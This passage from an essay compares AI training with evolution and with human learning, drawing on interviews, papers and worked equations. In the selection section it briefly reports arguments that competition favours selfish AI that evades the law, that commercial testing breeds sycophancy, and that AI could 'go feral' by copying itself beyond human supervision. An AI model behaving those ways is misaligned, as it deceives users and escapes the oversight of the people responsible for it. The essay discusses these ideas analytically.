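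Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle. A person's concept of death has no predictable location in the brain, so genes can't wire a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. He thinks the same is true of thoughts about family, cheating on a partner, or someone else's higher status. But genes can build circuits that respond to sensory input, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place. A crude detector for cute faces could trigger a reward, and learning could build on that.

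On this account, most human values come from simple inborn rewards combined with a lot of experience. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of Turner's wider theory, estimates that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, but describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

One objection is that the concept of a person may form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, so genes could specify its location. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept in their brains, yet they still care about others.

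Readers of the essay suggested less direct routes. A newly hatched chick may have a circuit that picks out any large moving thing that stays nearby, usually its mother, and the chick then learns to recognise her in detail. If a human is there instead, the chick may follow them. Turner answered that imprinting relies on the senses, so it is consistent with his argument.

Another reader pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger and fear long before the cortex evolved. If the cortex learns partly by predicting the state of the body, its concept of a dangerous stranger will be linked to fear from the start, and genes won't have to locate that concept. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but he wanted evidence that this mechanism gives genes access to abstract concepts.

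Turner has since become less confident that genes cannot access such mental events. In 2022 his estimate of the chance that they can access several interesting ones moved between 3% and 8%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that can confine some of what a network learns to a chosen region. If engineers can influence where a concept forms, genes might be able to as well. A safer claim, which both Turner and his critics accept, is that genes shape values partly through bodily signals and rough sensory cues.

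### What a network starts without

A baby begins with a structured brain and drives, while a network begins with random weights. Defenders of the lifetime view can reply that the network inherits its architecture and loss function, which engineers refined over many years.

This is a good reply as far as structure goes. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, finds local patterns more easily than others, but it still has to learn each one. The adult-like wiring of a newborn's brain may likewise be architecture rather than knowledge. But the brain's architecture could be far richer than a network's. Byrnes says the cortex would still count as learning from scratch if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though he doubts it does. GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers of much the same design.

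The reply is much weaker on drives. The pre-training loss function measures only how well the network predicts the next token, and it stays the same throughout. Chen and Macosko's list of inborn aversions includes pain, thirst, itch, nausea and loneliness, and they think curiosity and compassion are partly inborn too. These drives also change in strength, for example at puberty.

Drives also influence what a child learns from. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) describes how newborns prefer to look at faces, though researchers disagree about whether this is a special adaptation or a by-product of how vision develops. Babies can also cry or smile to bring a caregiver closer. During pre-training, by contrast, a network cannot influence which text comes next. Reinforcement learning later gives it some influence over what it learns from, but by then it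 has formed many of its concepts.

The lifetime view therefore works better as a comparison of a network to a cortex than to a whole child. It plausibly explains how a general learning algorithm can acquire knowledge that nobody programmed into it. It is less useful for understanding a network's goals, because pre-training has no counterpart to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

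## The case that training matches neither, or lies between

Some researchers accept neither comparison, for different reasons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks pre-training lies somewhere between evolution and human learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks it has no human counterpart. Richard Sutton thinks it differs from the way any animal learns, children included. A group that includes the political scientist Henry Farrell and the psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks we shouldn't compare a language model with a learner, because the model is more like a library.

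### Between evolution and learning

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel put a version of Sutton's view to Amodei. On this view, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built exercises to learn to use Excel or a web browser.

Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, because nobody sees trillions of words in a lifetime. But a language model starts from random weights, while a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore suggested that pre-training and reinforcement learning both belong in the "middle space" between human evolution and on-the-spot learning, and that in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term human learning. His scale runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reactions, and the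 stages of a language model fall between these points.

In-context learning is the easier of the two to place. Amodei says that models adapt very well within a context of a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 English words, or more than eighty hours of reading aloud. Nobody can hold that much in short-term memory. But a person who studied for eighty hours would remember some of it for years, while the model keeps nothing once the conversation ends.

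Pre-training is harder to place, because "between" could mean two things. Pre-training might have intermediate properties, such as being faster than evolution and slower than learning, or it might do part of what evolution does and part of what learning does. Amodei's reasons support the second reading, because a network has to acquire both the structure that babies inherit and the knowledge they pick up later, as Zador also concluded. In that case, pre-training covers a range on Amodei's scale rather than a single point.

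Patel objected that if training can use so much data because it partly does evolution's job, it should produce a model that learns quickly on the spot. Yet companies keep teaching models skills such as using Slack by building training environments, practice versions of software where a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

Amodei said that his company, at least, doesn't aim to teach a model every possible skill. It wants enough varied data for the model to generalise, as happened with pre-training. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of text. GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a much wider range of web pages. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on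 numbers it had never seen. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

This explains why a developer might train a model on Slack without caring much about Slack. It doesn't fully answer Patel, because an office worker who already uses email can learn Slack in an afternoon. Amodei's case would be stronger if models trained on enough programs could handle unfamiliar ones straight away, and weaker if developers had to keep adding an environment for every new tool. Neither result would show that training lies between evolution and a child's learning, since either a varied education or a varied ancestral environment could produce a flexible learner.

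### No human counterpart

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Patel offered Sutskever two possible human equivalents of pre-training: the first 13 to 18 years of life, when people produce little of economic value but learn how the world works, and three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw some resemblance to each and said that pre-training is an attempt to fill both roles, but he thought the differences were too big for either to count as an equivalent.

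Sutskever thinks training differs from a child's learning in both the amount of data and the depth of understanding. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it better and doesn't make the mistakes models make. Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when he points that out, it brings back the first.

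Sutskever was less sure about evolution, but he suspected that it gives us something pre-training may not. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something has gone wrong before the game ends. Evolution may have given people a simple, robust value function. Patel suggested that a model might pick one up from human text, which Sutskever thought possible but not obvious.

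These are suggestive examples more than firm evidence. A brain injury can affect more than emotion, and the looping bug is a fault of 2025 models that could disappear without training becoming any more like a childhood. (Sutskever has a separate argument, that people learn recently invented skills too well for evolution to explain it.)

Training could match neither evolution nor a child's learning exactly and still resemble both enough that knowing about them helps us predict a good deal about it. Amodei and Sutskever agree that pre-training plays part of the role of each, so they disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. The clearer difference is in what Sutskever wants to build next. He points out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by continuing to learn, and he imagines releasing an AI that is like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old and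 then learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

Karpathy calls models ghosts because of where their abilities come from. He told Patel that developers train models "by imitation of humans", using documents people have put on the internet. This process is very different from the one that produced animals, so he expects a different kind of mind. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), he lists some of what shaped animals: staying alive in a dangerous physical world, competing for status and mates, and keeping track of friends and enemies. Language models instead got most of their training signal from predicting human text, and he calls the result a "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of its data.

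Karpathy's phrase "our crappy evolution" describes the job pre-training does, while "ghost" describes the model it produces, so the two are compatible. His warning applies more to a model's motives than to its machinery, since he still compares the prompt to working memory and the transformer to a piece of cortex, and he thinks developers should make models more animal-like over time.

### Learning without being shown the answer

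Sutton says that children don't learn mainly by imitation. If they did, the contrast between ghosts and animals would be less sharp. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told Patel that he sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes to find out what happens. Nobody gives them examples of correct eye movements, whereas in supervised learning someone gives the learner the right output for each input. He says that psychologists recognise basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He dismisses school as a late and unusual exception, since squirrels learn all about the world without it.

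Sutton repeated the argument in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, alongside Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab. He gave the example of a pupil learning that the capital of France is Paris. The teacher supplies the answer, but not the muscle movements needed to say it. Javed added that copying Sutton's movements exactly wouldn't help, because the same movements in a different mouth would make a different sound.

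This is a good argument about muscles, but it applies less to language models. A model takes in text and produces text, so it never has to work out how to pronounce "Paris". Animals may lack supervised learning partly because no teacher can operate their bodies for them.

Sutton also accepts that animals learn by prediction, and Patel asked whether next-token prediction is an example of this. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model *should say*, not what the world will do in response. Patel is right about pre-training, when the text comes from other people, much as speech does for a listening child. Sutton is right about the model after release, when it uses the same kind of prediction to choose its own words.

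Sutton's deeper objection was that a system that only predicts text has no goal. He argued that it has no influence on what comes next, so nothing makes one action better than another. Patel answered that reinforcement learning gives models goals, and pointed to their gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because it involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

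Patel's best counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and nobody could work them all out by reasoning. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and the skill improves over generations. Sutton agreed, but called this copying a small addition to trial and error and prediction. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

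A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two men were talking past each other, Sutton about infants and Patel about scientists and engineers. That seems right. The seal hunters show that imitation matters for what people can achieve together, but they could see, walk and use their hands before anyone taught them to hunt. Karpathy concedes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that supervised learning is almost absent among animals, though he defends it as practical. Patel later wrote that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other, and that a model of what people do can help a system learn how the world works.

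By 2026 the two sides were closer on pre-training. When one of the Sequoia investors said that school had given him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge, Javed agreed that an AI should learn from human culture as part of its experience, and said developers could do as much pre-training as they liked. He and Sutton object to the weights being fixed afterward. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet. A model with fixed weights can adjust to new information in its context, but it can't rebuild an ability that way.

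A released model's weights are fixed, which is a problem for both analogies. On the lifetime view, the model is like someone who stopped forming long-term memories on leaving school. On the evolution view, its life has just begun, but it has to do all its learning in context, which Sutton and Javed consider too shallow. Letting the weights change is also hard because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Sutton and Javed hope to solve this by giving each weight its own learned step size and by adding new random units as training continues.

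### More like a library than a mind

Javed treats culture as something a learner takes in. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think that language models are themselves part of how culture reaches people. They compare the models with writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have found out. They also compare the models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense information. A price sums up many facts about how people make and use a product, so a buyer doesn't need to know them. Such summaries lose detail, as does a language model's summary of its training text.

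A model can also do things that a library catalogue can't, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. But on this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's outputs.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the group, defines "cultural technology" more narrowly. Culture always passes between minds through something external, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and Shalizi (2025) reserves the term for things that change this process. Printing and sound recording qualify, but steam power doesn't, even though it changed culture enormously. Language models also qualify, and he calls them a new form of information retrieval.

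If this is right, a model's need for so much text isn't a sign that it learns slowly, just as a library with ten million books isn't a slower learner than one with a million. There would also be little point in asking what goals the model acquired in training. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and come up with new goals, and that large models don't. They think chatbots seem like agents, as Peter Rabbit does, because people find information easier to take in when it comes from a character. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper from the same collaboration, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

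The claim about agents is the weakest part of the case. Farrell and colleagues argued in March 2025 that making models bigger wouldn't turn them into agents, though they allowed that other AI systems might one day be agents. But besides making models bigger, developers have used reinforcement learning to train them to operate software, check the results and try again, and the models now work as agents. The Olympiad results are also hard to describe as retrieval, since the problems are new each year. The group's point about where the knowledge comes from is stronger, because even these models start from a huge body of human writing.

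The library comparison also leaves open whether training is more like evolution or more like learning. It describes what a finished model is and what people use it for, whereas the evolution and lifetime views are about how the model came to be that way. A librarian adds a book by putting it on a shelf, which is too unlike adjusting billions of weights to help answer that question.

### Selection between models

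People have kept some cultural technologies and abandoned others, and they do the same with AI models. The biologists' definition of natural selection fits this process quite literally. A training run usually produces one network, but many are on the market, and developers and customers decide which ones have successors.

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The systems vary, and some spread widely while others disappear. New systems also resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier models, imitate successful ones and reuse architectures and datasets even when they train from scratch. Hendrycks calls this resemblance "retention" and argues that selection doesn't require reproduction.

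He illustrates this with web browsers. Early ones such as Mosaic did little more than display simple pages. Chrome added features users wanted, and it spread, while Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many sites, and people stopped using it. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, shares Chrome's underlying technology. Browsers also seem to meet Okasha's requirement of a direct link between success and inheritance, since companies copy the products that do well.

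Hendrycks predicts that this process will favour selfish AI, by which he means AI that behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by their rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so the tendency spreads without any malice. Similarly, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. If those options help it make more money, competing firms will be under pressure to use similar systems.

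Karpathy describes a milder form of the same pressure, which he calls "commercial evolution". Developers show different versions of a model to different groups of users and keep the version that brings more people back each day. He thinks this encourages sycophancy, because people like agreement and praise. He also thinks the pressure is less general on models than on animals, which makes models' abilities more uneven. An animal that fails at one important task may die, but a model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" can still succeed commercially.

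In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They argue that some processes are more Darwinian than others, and that AI development is less Darwinian than most biology because companies borrow from one another and, most importantly, because engineers choose with some foresight, which natural selection lacks.

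They therefore prefer a comparison with domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for both dogs and wolves, so we can't tell from them alone whether selection will produce selfishness. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could do the same with AI.

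Hendrycks would reply that nobody controls a competitive market. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators enforce standards. They admit that AI has many more uses than aircraft and that its designers understand it less well. But breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA, and their selection still wasn't blind. Boudry and Friederich do share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision.

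Domestication seems the better description of AI development so far, but it is less reassuring than the example of dogs suggests. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, observed that breeders can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks likewise distinguishes being useful from *appearing* useful, and points out that either can help a product sell. If users reward the appearance, we would expect sycophancy. It can spread while people fully control which models have successors, and it doesn't require a model to want to survive.

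All this selection acts on finished models and the methods used to make them, much as Turing's experimenter chose between child machines. Each training run happens within a single generation. The most literally Darwinian process in AI therefore fits the lifetime view, in which evolution corresponds to developers' work rather than to training. The division is less clear when developers build a new model by continuing to train an old one, because the new model inherits the old one's weights. But for training itself to count as evolution, something like selection must also happen inside the training run.

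## Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think selection happens inside a training run, and they describe each step of gradient descent as a small mutation. The standard equation in biology for how a trait responds to selection gives this claim some support, because it looks very much like the gradient descent update.

### Two similar equations

In one step, gradient descent changes the weights by

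Δθ = −η∇L

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande worked out how selection changes a trait that many genes influence, such as the length of a wolf's legs. In one generation, the population's average changes by

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the average value of the trait and Δz̄ is the change in it. W̄ is mean fitness, the average number of surviving offspring. The selection gradient, ∇ln W̄, is how fast the logarithm of mean fitness rises as the average trait increases. G is the additive genetic variance, roughly the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit from their parents. If every wolf in a pack has the same genes for leg length, G is zero, and the average leg length doesn't change even if longer legs would be useful.

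With several traits, G becomes a matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the traits, and the other entries measure how much each pair of traits varies together. If the genes that lengthen legs also enlarge ears, selection for long legs will also give wolves bigger ears.

The parts of the two equations match up well. The average trait corresponds to the weights, log mean fitness to the negative of the loss, and G to the learning rate. But engineers choose the learning rate, whereas G depends on which individuals are alive.

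Lande's equation is also an idealisation. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that it assumes an infinite, sexually reproducing population and traits shaped by very many genes, each with a tiny effect. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, says the closely related breeder's equation assumes that the parents' genotypes follow a bell curve, which nobody can check directly.

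### A worked example

Suppose a network has a single weight θ, its loss is (θ−3)², and training starts at θ = 0. The slope of the loss there is −6, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6.

Now imagine a large population in which θ follows a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 0.1. Offspring copy their parents exactly, and fitness is exp(−(θ−3)²). (Biologists often write fitness as an exponential, partly because an exponential can't be negative.) Compared with an individual at 0, one at 0.3 leaves about 5.5 times as many offspring, and one at −0.3 leaves about 15% as many. The next generation's average θ is 0.5.

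In general, the average of a population with variance V moves from 0 to 6V/(1+2V). The table compares this with a gradient step whose learning rate is V.

| Learning rate or variance | Gradient step moves to | Selection moves the average to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

Gradient descent and selection make almost the same move when the population is tightly clustered. Their moves differ more as the population spreads out, because gradient descent uses the slope at one point, while selection depends on how well every member of the population does. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent jumps past the target and ends up as far from it as it started, but selection can't overshoot in this example.

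Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. In the middle row, the variance falls from 0.1 to about 0.083 in one generation, which is like cutting the learning rate by a sixth. Unless mutation replaces the lost variation, the population will adapt more slowly.

### How far the likeness extends

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that blind mutation can imitate gradient descent. The method adds a small random number to every weight of a network and compares the loss before and after. In the strictest version, it keeps the mutant if its loss is no higher and otherwise goes back to the original. The paper proves that as the mutations become very small, this amounts to gradient descent plus random noise, with steps whose length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

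A less strict version sometimes keeps a harmful mutation. On average, it is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with 7,489 weights learning a sine curve. Individual runs fluctuated, but the weights averaged over 100 runs were almost the same as those gradient descent produced. With larger mutations, the weights no longer matched.

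This procedure doesn't need a population, which makes it easier to describe the training of a single network as evolution. But it is a very limited version of natural selection, since a mutant either replaces its only parent or disappears. Grimmer (2026) objects in *Direct From Darwin* that the rule for accepting mutations comes from statistical physics and that evolutionary biologists learn nothing from it.

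Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, starts instead from a population that reproduces asexually and mutates blindly. As long as a lineage is tightly clustered, its average moves up the gradient of log fitness, and its variance acts as the learning rate. But mutation keeps adding variance, so the cluster spreads. Grimmer therefore follows only a randomly chosen part of the lineage in each generation. This adds noise that acts like genetic drift, the chance changes that occur in a small group. He proves how much noise is needed and shows that adding it to stochastic gradient descent (the usual kind, which computes each gradient from a sample of the data) makes it a faithful simulation of evolution.

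Engineers don't normally add this noise, so Grimmer's result is about a modified form of training. Developers also tend to train language models with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, and Grimmer has to alter part of it to make it fit his account. The lack of drift can matter too, as in a maze he describes where fitness is the same along every corridor, zero at the walls and higher outside. A drifting lineage will almost certainly find the exit eventually, but gradient descent without noise would never leave its starting point because fitness is flat there.

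Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, looks for a form that covers nearly every such process. He begins with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here w is relative fitness. The first term, a covariance, is the change caused by individuals with some values of θ leaving more offspring than others. The second is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness. From this Frank derives a general rule, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is usually the slope of performance, M rescales the step in each direction, b covers other contributions such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In Lande's equation M is the matrix G, and in plain gradient descent it is the learning rate.

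Frank says this rule is a way of describing change, not a hypothesis that evidence could refute. It also covers Bayesian updating, the standard account of how a rational person should revise a belief. Suppose someone estimates a quantity at 0, with a variance of 0.1, and gets a measurement of 3, with a variance of 0.5. Bayes's rule moves the estimate to 0.5, by the same arithmetic that moved the population's average. Because the rule fits both a breeding population and a person weighing evidence, we can't use it to decide which of them training resembles.

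The computer scientist Leslie Valiant went further in *Evolvability* (2009), which defines evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In his model, a genome encodes a rule for responding to circumstances, and fitness measures how often the response is right. Mutation produces variants of the rule, and selection depends only on their overall performance. Valiant asks what can evolve with a reasonable number of individuals and generations, and shows that anything evolvable in this sense is also learnable from statistics about examples.

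In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008), Vitaly Feldman identified the restriction, working from an earlier version of Valiant's paper. Evolution can do exactly what a learner could do if its only feedback were how well each guess correlates with the right answer. If the learner knows in advance how common each circumstance is, this restriction makes little difference. If it doesn't, evolution can't acquire some simple rules that an ordinary statistical learner can, such as adding up weighted evidence and comparing the total with a threshold. On this theory evolution is a form of learning with poorer feedback, so showing that training is learning wouldn't by itself show that it isn't evolution.

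### Where the likeness fails

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection acting on populations over generations. Gradient descent doesn't meet this definition.

In Lewontin's terms, a large training run has no variation among individuals at any moment, and every version of the network has exactly one successor. The run uses thousands of chips, but the copies of the network on them share the same weights and pool their gradients before each update. Some people count all the possible weight settings as the population, but a setting that no network has can't leave offspring.

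The two linguists also overstate the number of generations. They write that models go through billions of updates, and more generations of selection than have occurred in the history of life. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, which makes roughly 100,000 updates. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes would go through that many generations in about four years.

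Mutation is blind, meaning that a change is no more likely to arise because it would be useful. In the worked example, half the population starts below 0, on the wrong side, and the average improves because these individuals leave few offspring. Gradient descent never tries a value below 0, because it calculates which way to move before moving. Each step is based on a small sample of text, so it can make the network worse at other text, but training normally keeps the step anyway. Variation and selection are separate in evolution, and gradient descent has no counterpart to either one alone.

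The feedback also differs. When a wolf starves, its death counts against its whole genome and doesn't show which gene was at fault. Selection can separate good genes from bad ones only because they occur in different combinations in many other wolves. Backpropagation instead calculates a separate slope for every weight, so training on one passage of text can strengthen one connection and weaken its neighbour.

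Buckman has a good reply to much of this. He accepts that backpropagation is "vastly more efficient" than natural selection, but sees both as ways of calculating the same update. He is right if the population is tightly clustered and we only want to know which way the system will move.

But the method affects where a system can end up. A population can carry a rare variant for many generations before it becomes useful. Selection can also act on anything that affects survival, whereas backpropagation needs the loss to vary smoothly with each weight. Grimmer's derivation also assumes that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what its rivals are like. This is often false of animals, as the cub-killing lions show. The assumption fits pre-training better, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

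Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because it favours successful attempts over failed ones. However, the varied attempts all come from the same network, which doesn't change until the next update.

### Learning from scores alone

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's score, and its backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Someone who could see only the score might instead change one weight slightly, run the network again, and repeat this for every other weight. With a billion weights, a single update would take a billion runs.

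Nudging all the weights at random and seeing whether the score improves is quicker, but the result is much noisier. If the score rises, every change gets some of the credit, including the harmful ones. If we average n such trials on a network with N weights, the squared error of the gradient estimate is about N/n times the squared length of the true gradient, even if each trial perfectly measures the slope in its own random direction. With a billion weights and thirty trials, that ratio is about 33 million.

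Researchers therefore long assumed that this approach, known as evolution strategies, was hopeless for large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, cite an analysis in which the work of searching through weights grows with the square of their number. They tried evolution strategies on language models with half a billion to 8 billion weights. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies' answers. They then moved the original model towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

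The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of one 3-billion-weight model from 10% to 60.5%. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, reached 32.5%. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models.

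Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), using two of the smaller models and a different version of GRPO. This time GRPO did better on Countdown.

| Accuracy on Countdown (%) | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
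| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

GRPO's scores changed far more between the two studies than those of evolution strategies, so the large lead for evolution strategies in the first study may be due in large part to how GRPO was run there. Across four sets of maths and reasoning problems, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. It is still remarkable that evolution strategies come so close with 30 random trials per update.

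They probably can because most of the learning has already happened in pre-training. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a finding that the fine-tuning loss curves sharply in only a few directions. If the score depends mainly on those directions, large errors in the others barely lower it.

The errors may do harm elsewhere, though. Abdi and colleagues kept training the Qwen model on Countdown after its score had levelled off, and its accuracy on an older test of common sense fell by about 10%. With GRPO it stayed steady. Evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far and had changed nearly all of them, whereas GRPO left around 95% almost unchanged. This looks like genetic drift in a small population, where traits not under selection change at random. But the result covers only one model and one new task. When Qiu and colleagues trained a larger model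 to give shorter answers, evolution strategies changed its behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made much larger populations practical. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each mutation of a table of weights from one column and one row of random numbers, so a chip can test many mutants at once without storing a full copy of each. They used it to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics. The model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 7% to 33% after 12 hours on 32 chips.

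They also trained a small language model from random weights. A population of two did badly. With 1,048,576 mutants per update, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same width and depth trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). But it needed about 180 times as much chip time, and the two models had different designs, so we can't credit the whole difference to the training method. The experiment fits the expectation that learning from scores alone takes a lot of computation when a network still has everything to learn.

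Sarkar and colleagues also proved when such a method follows the gradient. The mutations have to shrink as the network grows, because tiny changes to a billion weights add up to a large change. The update approaches the true gradient if the mutations shrink fast enough, but can otherwise become very inaccurate. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) showed that for a quadratic loss, such as the one in the worked example, EGGROLL recovers the gradient exactly on average, whatever the size of the mutations. An evolution strategy that scored the population by its loss, instead of by an exponential of the loss, would therefore move to 0.6 on average, as gradient descent does.

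Methods based on mutation and scoring can train networks in place of gradient descent, though less efficiently. That doesn't make gradient descent a kind of selection, and evolution strategies themselves are only loosely Darwinian, because the mutants have no descendants of their own. The algorithm blends their changes into a single network, discards the mutants, and makes a new set.

### Brains and backpropagation

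Brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, at least not exactly, as Francis Crick argued in 1989. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signals forwards, but synapses mostly work in one direction, and nobody has found a return path with matching strengths. If brains did learn this way, backpropagation's separate signal for each weight would be good evidence for the lifetime view.

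Brains might manage with an approximation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that an artificial network can learn even when errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adjust to suit them. Later researchers found that this method works much less well on hard image recognition tasks. Some parts of the brain also seem to have fairly specific error signals. In the cerebellum, each of the main output cells receives a single fibre that many neuroscientists think carries information about mistakes.

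Other learning in the brain may be closer to evolution strategies. A young zebra finch babbles before it can sing, and one of its brain circuits adds random variation to the song. In a 2007 model by Ila Fiete, Michale Fee and Sebastian Seung, another part of the brain evaluates the result and broadcasts a single signal, which strengthens whichever connections the variation affected. On average, the song then improves along a gradient that no part of the brain has calculated. This learning happens within one lifetime, yet it relies on random variation and an overall score. The mathematics of gradient descent therefore doesn't by itself favor the lifetime view, since a child's brain may also have to learn without an exact error signal for each connection.

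## What is inherited and what is learned afterwards

Children don't inherit the connections their parents' brains formed through learning. A violinist's children inherit her genes but have to learn the violin from the beginning, whereas every copy of a language model has all the weights that training produced. If training is like evolution, those weights are the model's inheritance, so it makes sense to compare how much information the weights and a genome each hold, and how quickly each gains it.

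### Three stores of information

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four letters, so each base can carry two bits, and the whole genome can carry 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes. (When Patel interviewed Karpathy he gave the figure as three gigabytes, which allots a whole byte to each base. People also have two copies of the genome, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little.)

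An adult human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses or more. Storing just one bit for each would take at least 12.5 terabytes, about sixteen thousand times what the human genome can carry. A full wiring list would be much longer, because naming one neuron out of ten billion takes about 33 bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the wiring of the human cortex would take about 260 terabytes, more than 300,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold its full wiring, because a table with an entry for every possible pair of its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits and the genome can carry about 200 million.

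A language model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, or about 2,600 human genomes. So if weights correspond to genes, the model inherits far more information than we do. If training is more like a child's learning, the counterpart of the genome is the training program. Ten thousand lines of code at forty characters a line would take up 0.4 megabytes, around a two-thousandth of a genome, so the genome is about as many times larger than the program as it is smaller than the weights.

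The third store is the context window, the stretch of text that a model can use at once. As the model processes a prompt, it keeps a record of each token to use when processing later ones. In Patel's example, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, this record takes 320 kilobytes per token.

| Store | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Training program of 10,000 lines | 0.4 megabytes |
| Human genome | 0.78 gigabytes |
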